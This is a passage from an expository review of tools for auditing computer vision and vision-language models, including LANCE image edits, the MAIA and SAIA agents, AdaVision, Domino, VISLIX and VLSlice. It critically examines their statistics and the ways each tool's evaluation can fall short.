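Prabhu and colleagues tested LANCE on Hard ImageNet, a benchmark of 15 classes for which ImageNet models rely heavily on context. The classes include dog sled, howler monkey, seat belt, hockey puck and swimming cap. The final set had 781 edited pictures.

The team audited ResNet-50, two more recent networks (ViT-B and ConvNeXt) and CLIP, and added two sets of images for comparison. For the reconstructions, the pipeline inverted each photograph and regenerated it with the caption unchanged. For the random edits, a language model replaced one random word of the caption. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the model's first answer was right.

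| Audited model | Original | Reconstructed | Random word changed | LANCE | Drop with LANCE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% | 5.8 |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% | 6.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% | 4.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% | 8.0 |

All four models did worse on LANCE's pictures than on the originals, and their first-answer accuracy was also lower than on the random edits. But the random edits reduced top-5 accuracy more than LANCE's did for ResNet-50 (3.6 points compared with 2.9) and CLIP (3.5 compared with 2.6). Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the true class is among the model's five most likely labels.

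To find out which kinds of change mattered, the team measured how far each edit moved the model's confidence in the true class y:

Δp = |p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|

Background changes had the largest effect, followed by style changes. Δp is an absolute value, so it measures sensitivity rather than harm, and an edit that raises the confidence from 0.7 to 0.9 counts as much as one that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.7. ResNet-50 was the most sensitive of the four models by this measure, though CLIP and ViT-B lost more accuracy.

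In one of the clearest individual cases, ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled with huskies but not with schnauzers, possibly because few schnauzers pull sleds in the training photographs. The same model mistook a howler monkey for a chimpanzee after an edit turned the photograph into an image of a sculpture. Its confidence also fell for "dog sled" when the weather became misty and for "seat belt" when the buckle changed from silver to gold.

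Single pictures can mislead, so the team also looked for patterns within a class. It grouped similar edits by applying a standard clustering method to CLIP embeddings of the old and new words, then picked out the groups with the largest Δp. For ResNet-50, these groups involved changes in background colour for howler monkeys, changes in the type of vehicle for seat belts, and changes from photograph to painting for sunglasses. When the team turned photographs of all 15 classes into paintings, accuracy fell in every class except baseball player.

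### Whether the drop measures the edited detail

Accuracy can be lower on edited pictures for at least three reasons besides the detail that the caption names. The edited picture may no longer show the labelled object, the editing may have damaged the picture, or the edited set may contain a different mix of classes. Each could account for part of a drop of four to eight points.

To check the labels, the team asked 15 outside raters to judge 50 edited pictures, ten for each kind of change. The raters found the original label still plausible in 95% of cases. The remaining 5% is about the same size as the effect that LANCE measures.

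In the worst case, if ResNet-50 got all the doubtful pictures wrong, its 74.0% would come entirely from the other 95% of pictures, and its accuracy on them would be 74.0 / 0.95 = 77.9%. The drop from the original photographs would then shrink from 5.8 points to about 2. The same calculation leaves a drop of 2.3 points for ViT-B, 5.4 for CLIP and none for ConvNeXt. It also removes the drop in top-5 accuracy for all four models.

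This is a bound that the published figures allow, not an estimate, because a classifier sometimes gives the original label even after the object has gone, when the surroundings still suggest it. If ResNet-50 got half of the doubtful pictures right, its drop would be about 4.6 points. The 5% is also uncertain, since with 50 pictures the true share of doubtful labels could be from about 1% to 15%.

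Label plausibility was lowest for changes to backgrounds and styles (93% each), the two kinds of change that affected the models most. Background changes also scored lowest on whether the image showed the requested change (3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.7 overall), because the editor sometimes altered the wrong region. Some of the models' apparent sensitivity to backgrounds may therefore be due to bad edits.

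Prabhu and colleagues reply that their filters on captions and pictures remove many bad edits, and that the remaining failures are too rare to explain the results. Raters gave the pictures 4.2 out of 5 for realism and 4.5 for changing only what the edit required. They also argue that the generation process does not lower accuracy by itself, because accuracy on the reconstructions was almost the same as on the original photographs.

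The reconstructions are a fair test of whether inversion and redrawing damage a photograph. They say less about editing, which changes pictures much more. The paper's own figures show this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how different two sets of images are. It passes both sets through the Inception network and summarises the network's features for each set by their mean μ and covariance Σ, which records how the features vary together. The distance is

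FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the entries on the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two spreads. If the averages are 5 and 7 and the spreads are 1 and 2, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5. Identical sets score 0.

The reconstructions had an FID of 13.6 against the original photographs, and LANCE's pictures had one of 55.4. A high FID does not prove that editing damaged the pictures, since moving a sled from a forest to a city street should change the features. But a model that performs well on the reconstructions may still fail because of editing faults that appear only in heavier changes.

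The random edits are a better control because they scored 51.6, nearly as far from the originals as LANCE's pictures. ResNet-50 lost only 1.0 point on them and ConvNeXt lost none, so heavy editing in general does not explain these two models' drops. Random word changes alone produced 6.1 points of CLIP's 8.0-point drop, so most of that drop appears without any careful choice of what to change.

The way the team built the control may explain CLIP's result. The team kept a random edit only if CLIP scored the picture as closer to the new word than to the old one, so CLIP was selecting pictures for its own test. If the replaced word was related to the class, this rule would favour pictures for which CLIP's scores had moved away from the right label. The two rules the team added for random edits don't ensure that the original label still applies either, so some of these pictures may show something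 else.

The random set is also small. The published percentages correspond to 576 original photographs, 387 random edits and 781 LANCE edits. For the difference between LANCE and random edits, a rough test that treats every picture as independent gives a p-value of about 0.04 on ConvNeXt, 0.07 on ResNet-50, 0.23 on ViT-B and 0.55 on CLIP. Some edited pictures come from the same photograph, so the real uncertainty is larger.

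LANCE's drop in accuracy can also come from a change in the mix of classes. The drop is the average over all edited pictures minus the average over all originals, and the filters kept many more edits for some classes than for others. Suppose a model gets 90% of one class right and 60% of another, with 100 photographs of each, for an average of 75%. If 100 edits of the first class and 300 of the second pass the filters, the average falls to 67.5% even if the edits have no effect.

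This could affect the real results, because swimming caps had more surviving edits than most classes and were also among the hardest for all the models. Comparing each edited picture with its own original would remove the problem. Δp compares pairs this way, but it loses the direction of the change.

These objections apply most to the average drop. An individual finding such as the dog sled needs a different check, because a single failure could come from a bad edit that bent the harness or left half a sled. Prabhu and colleagues tried other breeds, including popular sled dogs, and ResNet-50's confidence also fell considerably with those. This suggests that the model relies on huskies in particular, but the same drops would occur if the editor damaged the sled whenever it redrew the dogs. Replacing "husky dogs" with "Siberian huskies" would help separate these explanations, since the editor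 would have to redraw the dogs without changing the breed.

### Agents that choose their own edits

LANCE applies the same five kinds of change to every photograph, and the result of one edit doesn't affect the next. An agent, a language model that can call other programs and act on the results, can choose each test based on earlier results. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) at MIT built an agent called MAIA, which uses GPT-4V, a chat model that accepts images.

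A user asks MAIA a question such as "In which settings does this classifier fail to recognise Labradors?" The agent answers by writing short Python programs that call tools. One tool finds the 15 real photographs to which the audited model responds most strongly. Another generates pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a third edits a picture with InstructPix2Pix, following an instruction such as "replace the bowtie with a plain shirt". MAIA uses the audited model's scores to revise its hypothesis, then runs another test.

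In one demonstration, the team trained a ResNet-18 on artificial pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own kind of background. MAIA examined 50 of the network's internal features and kept the 22 it judged to respond to a breed regardless of background. A classifier restricted to these features was right on 83.7% of test pictures with changed backgrounds, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 75.7% for 22 features chosen by a standard statistical method. This is indirect evidence that MAIA's experiments found the network's reliance on backgrounds.

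The search for weaknesses in an ordinary classifier was more exploratory. MAIA looked for settings in which ResNet-152 gave lower probabilities to a class, and the team describes the results as broad categories of failure. One limit was the image editor, InstructPix2Pix, which sometimes failed to carry out instructions. The team told MAIA to ask for replacements instead of removals, but some failures remained. MAIA also tended to favour evidence for its current hypothesis and to draw conclusions from too few pictures. Rott Shaham and colleagues say that a person still has to supervise it, and that its failure to find a problem is not evidence that there is none.

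A later agent, SAIA, adds a test of its own conclusions. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) gave it tools like MAIA's and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to run it. Once the agent reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes prompts for two groups of pictures, one with the attribute that the audited model supposedly relies on and one without it. If the audited model's scores for the two groups are not far enough apart, the agent starts another round of experiments.

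Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with planted failures. Each model combined an object detector with a second detector for an attribute, and lowered its score when the attribute was missing. For example, one vase detector scores a vase higher when it holds flowers. A language model then compared the agents' descriptions with the planted attribute. In the strong setting, it preferred SAIA's descriptions to those of three alternatives, including a MAIA-style agent, 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

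The difference was larger when a model required two attributes at once, such as a bench being both wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both attributes in four out of five such models, and the MAIA-style agent did so in none. When either attribute was enough, SAIA found both in only one model out of five, perhaps because it stops once it has found a single explanation that works.

The team also tested SAIA with faulty image tools. In one test, they replaced half of the agent's prompts to the image generator with empty text, so the resulting pictures were unrelated to the experiment. In 80% of the affected trials, SAIA detected the problem and either changed its approach or ignored those pictures.

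In another trial, SAIA audited a tie detector that responded more strongly to ties on men, and the team made the image generator draw men in a fixed share of the pictures meant to show "a person". SAIA found the detector's dependence on gender at every level of generator bias, but it needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men. When a generator did not follow a prompt, SAIA often edited a real photograph instead.

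Finally, Li and colleagues used real photographs to check the agent's conclusions about two widely used models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8. The scores below are averages for pictures with and without the attribute. CLIP's scores are cosine similarities and YOLOv8's are confidence scores, so they can be compared only within a model.

| Audited model and target | Attribute the agent found | Generated pictures, with and without | Real photographs, with and without |
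|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | classroom | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.25, 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | traditional laboratory | 0.22, 0.16 | 0.21, 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | seen from behind or at an angle | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.18, 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | crosswalk | 0.54, 0.33 | 0.49, 0.07 |

The direction is the same in every row. CLIP's gaps are smaller on real photographs, and for a fifth target, wine glasses, the gap shrank from 0.06 to 0.01. YOLOv8's gaps are much larger, but the crosswalk may not explain all of the difference, because in real photographs pedestrians away from crosswalks may also be farther away or partly hidden. Editing the crosswalk out of a photograph would keep the pedestrian the same size and in the same place.

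A full run of ten rounds costs about $3 and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes, but most runs stop after two to four rounds. Researchers still use MAIA as well, and *AnyBottle* (2026) has it name the concepts inside a vision model by generating and editing images for 25 rounds. Because it is instructed to prefer one to three prompts or edits at a time, each experiment is small, and MAIA's conclusions depend on how consistently the results repeat between rounds.

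### Checking that only the intended detail changed

Image editors have improved a great deal since Stable Diffusion 1.4, and some recent audits check each edit by comparing pixels. One of these is *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026), which was done at Mercedes-Benz and audits chat models that accept images. It uses two editors, FLUX.2 and Google's Gemini Image. The audited model answers a question about a photograph and explains its answer. A language model then picks out the visual details that the explanation cites, and an editor changes one of them. For instance, if the audited model says it recognised a racket by its strings, the editor replaces the strings with a solid surface. The audited model fails if it still cites the strings.

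The check finds the target with an object detector, and a segmentation model outlines it as a region M, with a small margin around it. The program then aligns the two pictures and marks every pixel p that changed noticeably, with Δ(p) = 1 for a changed pixel and 0 otherwise. It computes the changed share inside the region and outside it:

r_in = (1/|M|) Σ Δ(p) over p in M

r_out = (1/|M̄|) Σ Δ(p) over p outside M

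where |M| and |M̄| are the numbers of pixels inside and outside. An edit passes if r_in is above 10% and r_out is below 30%. If it fails, the editor tries once more, which rescues about 20% of the failures, and the team drops the rest from the scores.

The limits are loose. In a million-pixel picture with a 100,000-pixel target, an edit could change up to 270,000 pixels elsewhere and still pass. Dropping the failed edits also limits the scores to details that the editor can change cleanly.

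However, the choice of editor made little difference, and mattered less than the choice of auditing language model, which picks the details and judges the answers. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the audited model, the share of tests with both a consistent answer and a consistent explanation was 0.61 with Gemini Image as the editor and 0.60 with FLUX.2. With a different auditing language model, the shares were 0.53 and 0.54.

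A region check like this works for the racket but not for the changes that mattered most in LANCE's results. An edit that replaces the background or turns a photograph into a painting is meant to change nearly the whole picture. For a background edit, it would be more useful to outline the labelled object and check that the pixels inside it stay the same.

Even leading newer editors can redraw parts of a picture that they were supposed to leave alone. *MaskFlow* (2026) compares how well editors preserve the background of an infographic when asked to change one part, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. GPT Image 2 scored 0.68, FLUX.2 0.80 and Gemini 3 0.90. With MaskFlow's own method, which confines the change to a chosen region, FLUX.2 reached 0.9999. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, and they are for infographics rather than photographs. The LANCE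 developers list restricting edits to a region as a planned feature.

Research on image editors usually measures separately whether an edit preserves the picture's structure, leaves the background unchanged and matches the new text. *DirectEdit* (2026), for example, reports all three on a standard set of 700 images. Reporting these scores separately in an audit would show which kinds of edit the editor handles badly, but the editor's average score cannot show whether a particular picture is a valid test.

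Some unwanted changes fall inside the region that was supposed to change, where pixel checks cannot find them. Editing methods tend to change features together when those features usually occur together. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes an older family of methods in which changing hair colour can also change gender. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports that a rival method, used to make young faces old, put dark patches like beards on some women's chins.

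LANCE had a similar problem with a photograph labelled "miniskirt". The rewriter changed "woman" to "middle-aged woman", and the editor also changed her outfit to clothes associated with that age. Any change in the classifier's answer could come from her age or from her clothes, which are what the label describes.

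## People in the search: AdaVision and a controlled user study

The systems described so far need little human help until someone reads the results. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool that involves a person in the search itself. A language model proposes kinds of images, CLIP finds examples on the web, and the person decides whether the audited model handled each one correctly.

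### How AdaVision searches

The user starts with a short description, called a topic, such as "stop sign". AdaVision embeds the topic with CLIP and retrieves the closest images from LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion image-text pairs from the web. The audited model processes these images, and the user marks some of its answers as pass, fail or off-topic. An image is off-topic if it doesn't show a stop sign or would never occur in the intended application.

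The next query combines the topic with the failures found so far. AdaVision picks up to three of the marked images at random, giving image j the weight

αⱼ = 1 − yⱼ · sⱼ

where yⱼ is +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail, and sⱼ is the audited model's confidence in its answer. Suppose the user has marked two failures, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, and one pass with a confidence of 0.8. The weights are 1.9, 1.5 and 0.2, so each draw picks the confident failure 53% of the time and the pass only 6% of the time.

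AdaVision averages the embeddings of the chosen images with random weights, which gives an image vector qᵢ. It then combines this with the topic's text embedding qₜ:

q = [ sin((1 − λ)θ) / sin θ ] · qᵢ + [ sin(λθ) / sin θ ] · qₜ

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The query is the topic alone when λ is 1, the images alone when λ is 0, and a point on the arc between them otherwise. Some queries stay close to "stop sign", and others retrieve images much like the failures. If the first failures were signs half covered in snow, later batches will contain more snow, and the user can rename the topic to match.

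Two small support vector machines, like the ones Jain and colleagues used, reduce the labelling work. They take the CLIP embeddings of the image and of the audited model's answer. One predicts pass or fail, and the other predicts whether the image is off-topic. After every round, AdaVision retrains both in less than a second and puts the likely failures at the top of the list.

AdaVision gets new topics from GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. It fills in templates such as "List some unexpected places to see a {LABEL}" and collects the answers. It then prompts GPT-3 for more topics, using those that have already produced many failures as examples. The user chooses which suggestions to explore and can skip poor ones.

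### What 40 users found

Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field. Sixteen tested ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, on the ImageNet classes "banana" and "broom", which it gets right 90% of the time. Another 16 tested Google's commercial object detector on bicycles and stop signs. The remaining eight tested OFA-Huge, an image-captioning model, on scenes from kitchens and elementary schools. The classifier counted as failing only if it named something that was not in the picture, and the detector only if it found none of the bicycles or stop signs present.

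Each participant worked for two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, each on a different category. They had the full tool in one round. In the other, AdaVision searched using only the topic's text and offered no suggested topics or automatic labels. Participants found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool, and the difference was statistically significant in all three tasks.

The participants were also told to move on once a topic had produced enough failures, 8 for the detector and 10 for the other models. With the full tool, 28 of the 40 found at least one such topic and 12 found two or more, compared with 16 and 1 without adaptation. The failures included ViT-H/14 labelling bananas on kitchen counters as microwaves and the detector missing stop signs partly covered in snow.

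Both rounds involved a person, so the study measures the effect of adaptation, not of having a person involved. It also removed three features at once, but a separate experiment isolated one of them by comparing the two ways of retrieving images on 12 broad topics. One author labelled the top 100 images for each topic, and adaptive retrieval did better once it had found a few failures.

The number of failures is also a poor measure of how often the model fails. In a collection of 5 billion images, a persistent user could find ten failures on a kind of image that the model gets right 99% of the time. Testing whether the topic is a failure mode requires measuring the failure rate on new images.

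### AdaVision compared with Domino

Gao and colleagues measured these rates when they compared AdaVision with Domino, which clusters a classifier's results in CLIP's embedding space. They took five descriptions from each method for each of six ImageNet classes. The AdaVision topics came from 20-minute sessions with ViT-H/14, four run by users and two by one of the paper's authors. They reused these topics for ResNet-50 but ran Domino separately on each model.

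The team named Domino's clusters in two ways. In one, they chose from template phrases, as in the original method. In the other, they captioned every image in the cluster and kept the caption closest to the cluster's average. For each description, they retrieved new images from LAION-5B and labelled the first 50 that fitted, leaving out images that AdaVision users had already seen. The table gives the model's average failure rate on these images.

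| Images tested | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B, "a photo of" the class | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet validation images of the class | 11.5% | 23.7% |
| LAION-5B, Domino's template phrases | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| LAION-5B, Domino with captions | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| LAION-5B, AdaVision topics | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The Domino rows leave out descriptions that made no sense or did not mention the class. This removed 61.6% of the template phrases and 33.3% of the captions across the two audited models. Rejected descriptions included the phrase "a photo of setup by banana" and a caption for lemons that described three oranges and an apple. Captions omitted the class more often for ViT-H/14 (13 of 30) than for ResNet-50 (7 of 30). Domino's ViT-H/14 figures therefore come from only about ten phrases and 15 captions.

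The comparison favoured AdaVision, partly because of where each method looked for failures. Both methods choose their best five groups for each class, but the team chose the AdaVision topics with the most failures in LAION-5B, which also supplied the test images. Domino found its groups in ImageNet, so they had to carry over to a different collection.

The team gathered 50 images per AdaVision topic from Google Image Search as a partial check on whether the results depended on using one image collection. ViT-H/14 failed on 23.3% of these, compared with 27.4% of new images from LAION-5B, so the failure rate mostly carried over. The team did not run this check on Domino's descriptions.

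Domino also had few errors to divide among its five slices. With 50 validation images per class, a model that is right 90% of the time makes only five errors. With Domino's usual γ of 10, some slices contained no errors, so the team raised γ, the weight on labels and predictions, to 40.

Some of AdaVision's topics describe images that ImageNet barely covers, such as "lemon clipart", "toy banana" and "silhouette of a person flying on a broom". Whether a model's failures on these images matter depends on how the model is used, which a person can judge but an error rate doesn't measure. Other topics describe ordinary scenes, such as a wine bottle in a suitcase or a candle by a window in a snowstorm.

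A short fine-tuning run on 600 images, 20 from each topic, also raised ViT-H/14's accuracy on new images of the topics from 72.6% to 91.2%. Its accuracy did not change on ImageNet or fall on 19 lookalike topics, such as real microwaves in kitchens, so it had not simply learned to answer "banana" whenever it saw a counter. But fine-tuning on 600 ordinary pictures of the same six classes raised accuracy on the topics to 82.5%. Slightly more than half of the gain therefore came from extra training on those classes, and the rest from using images of topics where the model fails.

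### Whether people describe Domino's slices correctly

The comparison above tested descriptions that Domino produced automatically. People can also look at Domino's groups of images and say what the images have in common. Johnson and colleagues tested this at Carnegie Mellon University with 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning.

The audited model was a ResNet-18 that detects which objects appear in photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. The team built 60 slices of photographs from five classes (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli). Domino and PlaneSpot each supplied 20. Both methods take errors into account when clustering images, but PlaneSpot uses the audited model's own features and confidence instead of CLIP embeddings. The other 20 slices were random samples of the model's errors, used as a baseline.

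For each slice, a participant saw up to 20 photographs with the errors marked. They described one group on which they thought the model underperformed, selected the photographs that matched the description and rated how hard the description was to write. They did not know which method had produced the slice. Three people described each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

The team tested the hypotheses on COCO test photographs, using the CLIP search and hand check described earlier. Of these hypotheses, 136 had the required minimum of 15 matching photographs. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy on its matching photographs was more than 20 percentage points lower than on the 100 photographs closest to the plain class name.

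By this standard, 73% of the testable hypotheses were correct with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. The difference between Domino and random errors was significant (p = 0.0007). PlaneSpot did not differ significantly from either, although its difference from Domino was close to significant (p = 0.06).

The exact percentages depend on how the matching photographs were found and what they were compared with. CLIP tends to rank clear, unobstructed views highest. The model found the broccoli in 58% of all the broccoli photographs, but in 88% of the 100 closest to "a photo of broccoli". The main rule compares groups with those 100, so a group of broccoli photographs with 65% accuracy would count as a failure, even though the model does better on it than on all the broccoli photographs. Johnson and colleagues chose this comparison because the matching photographs come from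 the same kind of search and probably share its bias towards easy views.

They also tried two alternatives. One compared the same matching photographs with the whole class. The other also changed the search, ranking photographs by how much better they fitted the hypothesis than they fitted the class name.

| Source of the slices | Main rule | Compared with the whole class | New ranking, compared with the whole class |
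|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, so the finding that Domino helps is more reliable than any single percentage. Even people shown random errors formed a fair number of correct hypotheses, which suggests that people can learn something by looking through a model's mistakes without a tool.

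The main results leave out the 44 hypotheses with too few matching photographs. Many of these were probably testable, because the new ranking found enough photographs for 160 of the 180. The published percentages fit 32 correct out of 44 for Domino, 20 out of 41 for PlaneSpot and 18 out of 51 for random errors, so Domino lost 16 hypotheses and the random baseline only nine. If all 16 were wrong and all nine were right, the rates would be 53% and 45%, with Domino still slightly ahead. Domino's published 73% also covers only hypotheses that a CLIP search could match.

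### Coherence and correctness

Participants found the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random samples of errors. Their descriptions matched about 13 of the 20 photographs in those slices, compared with about 9 in the random samples. Earlier research often treated such coherence as a sign that a slice is useful.

Johnson and colleagues found no such link. Among the hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot, the number of matching photographs and the size of the performance gap had a rank correlation of 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two always rise together. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall.

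This test used only about 85 hypotheses, so the true correlation could be anywhere between roughly −0.14 and 0.29, which means any link is at most weak.

People also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from the two tools, and all three descriptions were different for 30%. They agreed, for example, on a slice that showed broccoli on pizza. The team treated two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so, which makes the estimate of disagreement conservative.

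Different descriptions of a slice can be compatible, since a photograph can show both children and a dinner table, and the model may do badly on both kinds of picture. But if a company relies on one engineer to describe each slice, the images it collects next may depend on which engineer it asked. Johnson and colleagues suggest having several people describe each slice and testing all their descriptions.

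### Why selecting errors can make a harmless group look like a failure

As with the snowy stop signs earlier, a slice's description usually fits many images that the tool did not choose, and the model may do well on those. A made-up example shows how large this effect can be.

Suppose a test set has 200 photographs of giraffes standing with zebras, and the model misses the giraffe in 30 of them. That is an error rate of 15%, which we can assume is the same as for giraffes in general. Now suppose the tool puts half of the errors into a slice but only 3% of the correct predictions. The error rate in the slice is

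(0.15 × 0.5) / (0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.03) ≈ 0.75

The user sees 20 photographs of giraffes with zebras, and the model gets 15 of them wrong. The slice is coherent and its description is accurate, but the model does no worse than usual on new photographs of giraffes with zebras.

Random samples of errors have the same problem to a greater degree, because every image in them is an error. Tools like Domino are supposed to help by also considering how similar the images are, but they still favour groups with many errors. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is why coherence did not predict correctness, although they did not test the explanation directly. They suggest that tools show a more representative sample of each group, including photographs the model got right.

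Collecting images that a model gets wrong also collects images that are mislabelled. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have relabelled since the original release. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. That share was 28% among images that a single ResNet-50 misclassified, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one test got wrong.

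If π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f is the share of images that the selection keeps, and c is the share of wrongly labelled images that it keeps, then the share of wrong labels among the kept images is πc/f. With all 66 classifiers, f is 3.8%, so c must be about 21%. The selection therefore kept less than 2% of the correctly labelled images. A wrongly labelled image was about 12 times as likely as a correctly labelled one to end up in the collection of "hard" images.

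This matters especially for strong models, because they make fewer real mistakes. When Guo kept only images that four particular models all got wrong, 10.8% of the images remained, and 41% of these had a wrong label. ViT-H/14 gets about 11.6% of ImageNet wrong. If its errors follow a similar pattern, about two in five are annotators' mistakes, and clusters of these errors partly reflect how people mislabel pictures. AdaVision largely avoids this because the user compares the model's answer with the picture rather than a stored label.

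### Two verdicts on Domino

Gao and colleagues concluded that Domino's groups are barely harder than average, while in Johnson and colleagues' study, Domino led people to correct hypotheses almost three times out of four. These results are compatible because the studies tested different things.

Part of the difference comes from who wrote the descriptions. Gao and colleagues tested phrases that Domino or a captioner had produced. Johnson and colleagues ignored Domino's phrases and asked people to describe the images it had grouped. Domino can group errors usefully and still describe the groups badly, for example with "a photo of setup by banana", which a person looking at photographs of bananas would be unlikely to write.

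The audited models also differed in accuracy. ViT-H/14 gets 88.4% of ImageNet right, and Domino had around five errors each for bananas and brooms. The ResNet-18 missed 17% to 42% of the objects in the five COCO classes, and the team gave Domino three quarters of the COCO images to search. A method that looks for patterns among errors is much more likely to succeed when there are many errors, and a smaller share of them will be label mistakes.

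The two studies also defined success differently. Johnson and colleagues set a threshold of 20 points and searched for matching photographs in the COCO test set the tools had used. Gao and colleagues averaged failure rates over all usable descriptions and measured them on images from another collection, which is a harder test.

Whether Domino found harder images also depends on the baseline. ViT-H/14 had a failure rate of 8.6% on images retrieved with Domino's template phrases. That is lower than the 11.5% for ImageNet's own images, but more than six times the 1.3% for images retrieved with the plain class name. The second comparison is closer to the one Johnson and colleagues used, since both sets of images come from the same kind of search. The gap there is about 7 points, well short of their threshold. AdaVision's average gap on the same basis was 27 points.

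Neither study compared people using Domino with people using AdaVision. A fair test would give both groups the same model to audit and the same amount of time, then measure how often the model fails on images that match their hypotheses, taken from a collection neither group had searched.

AdaVision lets users test an idea as soon as they have it, which is likely an advantage. Several participants in the study by Johnson and colleagues asked for this, and one wanted to retrieve other images to check a hypothesis. However, AdaVision looks for more images like the failures, which can strengthen users' belief in a wrong hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should also retrieve counterexamples, such as snowy stop signs that the detector identifies correctly.

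### VISLIX and what experts add

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for object detectors that finds slices automatically and also lets users define their own. It clusters a detector's missed objects and false detections using embeddings of each object and its surroundings. To explain an error, a vision-language model answers questions about the image while GPT-3.5 asks follow-up questions, for up to ten rounds. GPT-3.5 then summarises the explanations for each slice.

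Users can correct the explanations, select an area on a map of the errors to create a new slice, or search with a phrase. Six industry practitioners who work on driver assistance and autonomous driving tried the tool for half an hour. They examined detectors for cars, people, dogs and chairs trained on PASCAL, an older collection of everyday photographs.

The experts added slices that the clustering had missed. One found a dense, unmarked area on the map that contained many pictures of people with horses. Only 32% of the person detections in that slice were correct, compared with 61% for the detector as a whole. The experts also recognised label errors, including cars that the detector had found but the annotators had not marked.

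Another expert suspected that the car detector did badly in snow and searched for "Car in the snow weather". In the resulting slice, 38% of the detector's detections were correct (precision) and it found 27% of the real cars (recall), compared with about 80% and 78% overall.

The experiment doesn't show whether snow makes the detector worse, because the search covered only explanations of errors. It returned 13 of them, five false detections and eight missed cars. The tool then added correct detections only if their embeddings lay close to those errors, and the published figures imply that it added three. If the detector had also found 50 other cars in snow whose embeddings lay further away, the slice would not include them. To measure the effect of snow, the experiment would need to search all the snowy pictures, including those that the detector handled well.

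Some of the written explanations were also unreliable. For one group of false dog detections, the summary attributed the errors to the detector mistaking towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Most of the explanations for single images gave a better reason, that the detector had outlined only part of the dog. Two of the six experts said the explanations could be superficial.

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the person detector on training images that resembled eight slices the experts had saved. This raised its mean average precision from 0.754 to between 0.785 and 0.788, while the same extra training on the original data lowered it to 0.727. The eight slices combined the algorithm's suggestions with the experts' own, so the gain cannot be credited to either alone.

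The study in *VISLIX* had no comparison group, such as experts who saw only the automatic slices, so it shows that people notice things the clustering missed but not how much they add overall. The benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built for GH-ESD doesn't measure people's contribution either, because its experts only supplied the list of correct slices.

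## Searching for failures in vision-language models themselves

Most of the models audited so far take an image and return a label or a set of boxes. A vision-language model also takes text, so it can be asked any number of questions about one image, and no test set has the right answers to all of them. An audit therefore needs a way to decide which answers are right. The audited model also resembles the models that audit it, and sometimes belongs to the same family.

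### VLSlice and the user's query

VLSlice is a tool for finding groups of images that a model such as CLIP scores differently for a given caption. Slyman, Kahng and Lee (2023), in *VLSlice*, let the user steer the search, as AdaVision does. The user writes two captions, for example "A photo of a person" and "A photo of a CEO". From a large unlabelled collection, the tool keeps the images closest to the first caption (3,000 in the team's tests) and ranks them by similarity to each caption. The score of image i is the change in its percentile rank:

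ΔC(i) = Pₐ(i) − P_b(i)

where P_b is its rank for "person" and Pₐ its rank for "CEO". A photograph at the 40th percentile for "person" and the 90th for "CEO" scores 0.5. The subtraction is useful because a clear portrait matches both captions well, whatever CLIP associates with CEOs.

VLSlice clusters images that look alike and have similar scores, and the user collects clusters into a slice. VLSlice can then suggest similar-looking clusters whose scores have the opposite sign. In one case, a slice of people wearing glasses contained mostly men and had positive scores, while the suggested cluster showed women wearing glasses and had negative scores.

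Slyman and colleagues tested VLSlice on CLIP with 22 people who knew machine learning, randomly assigning each to use either VLSlice or a plain sorted list. VLSlice users collected about 85 more images per task (p = 0.017), and their slices were more coherent. One participant's slice showed that CLIP ranked people with darker skin lower for "CEO".

There is no right answer to check against, so the user decides whether a difference in rank amounts to a bias. The scores are changes in rank and average zero over the selected images, so they show which people CLIP ranks above others but not how strongly it favors them. CLIP also chooses the images, so a photograph never appears if CLIP fails to match the person in it with "person". Slyman and colleagues warn that the tool cannot show that a bias is absent.

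### REVELIO and combinations of concepts

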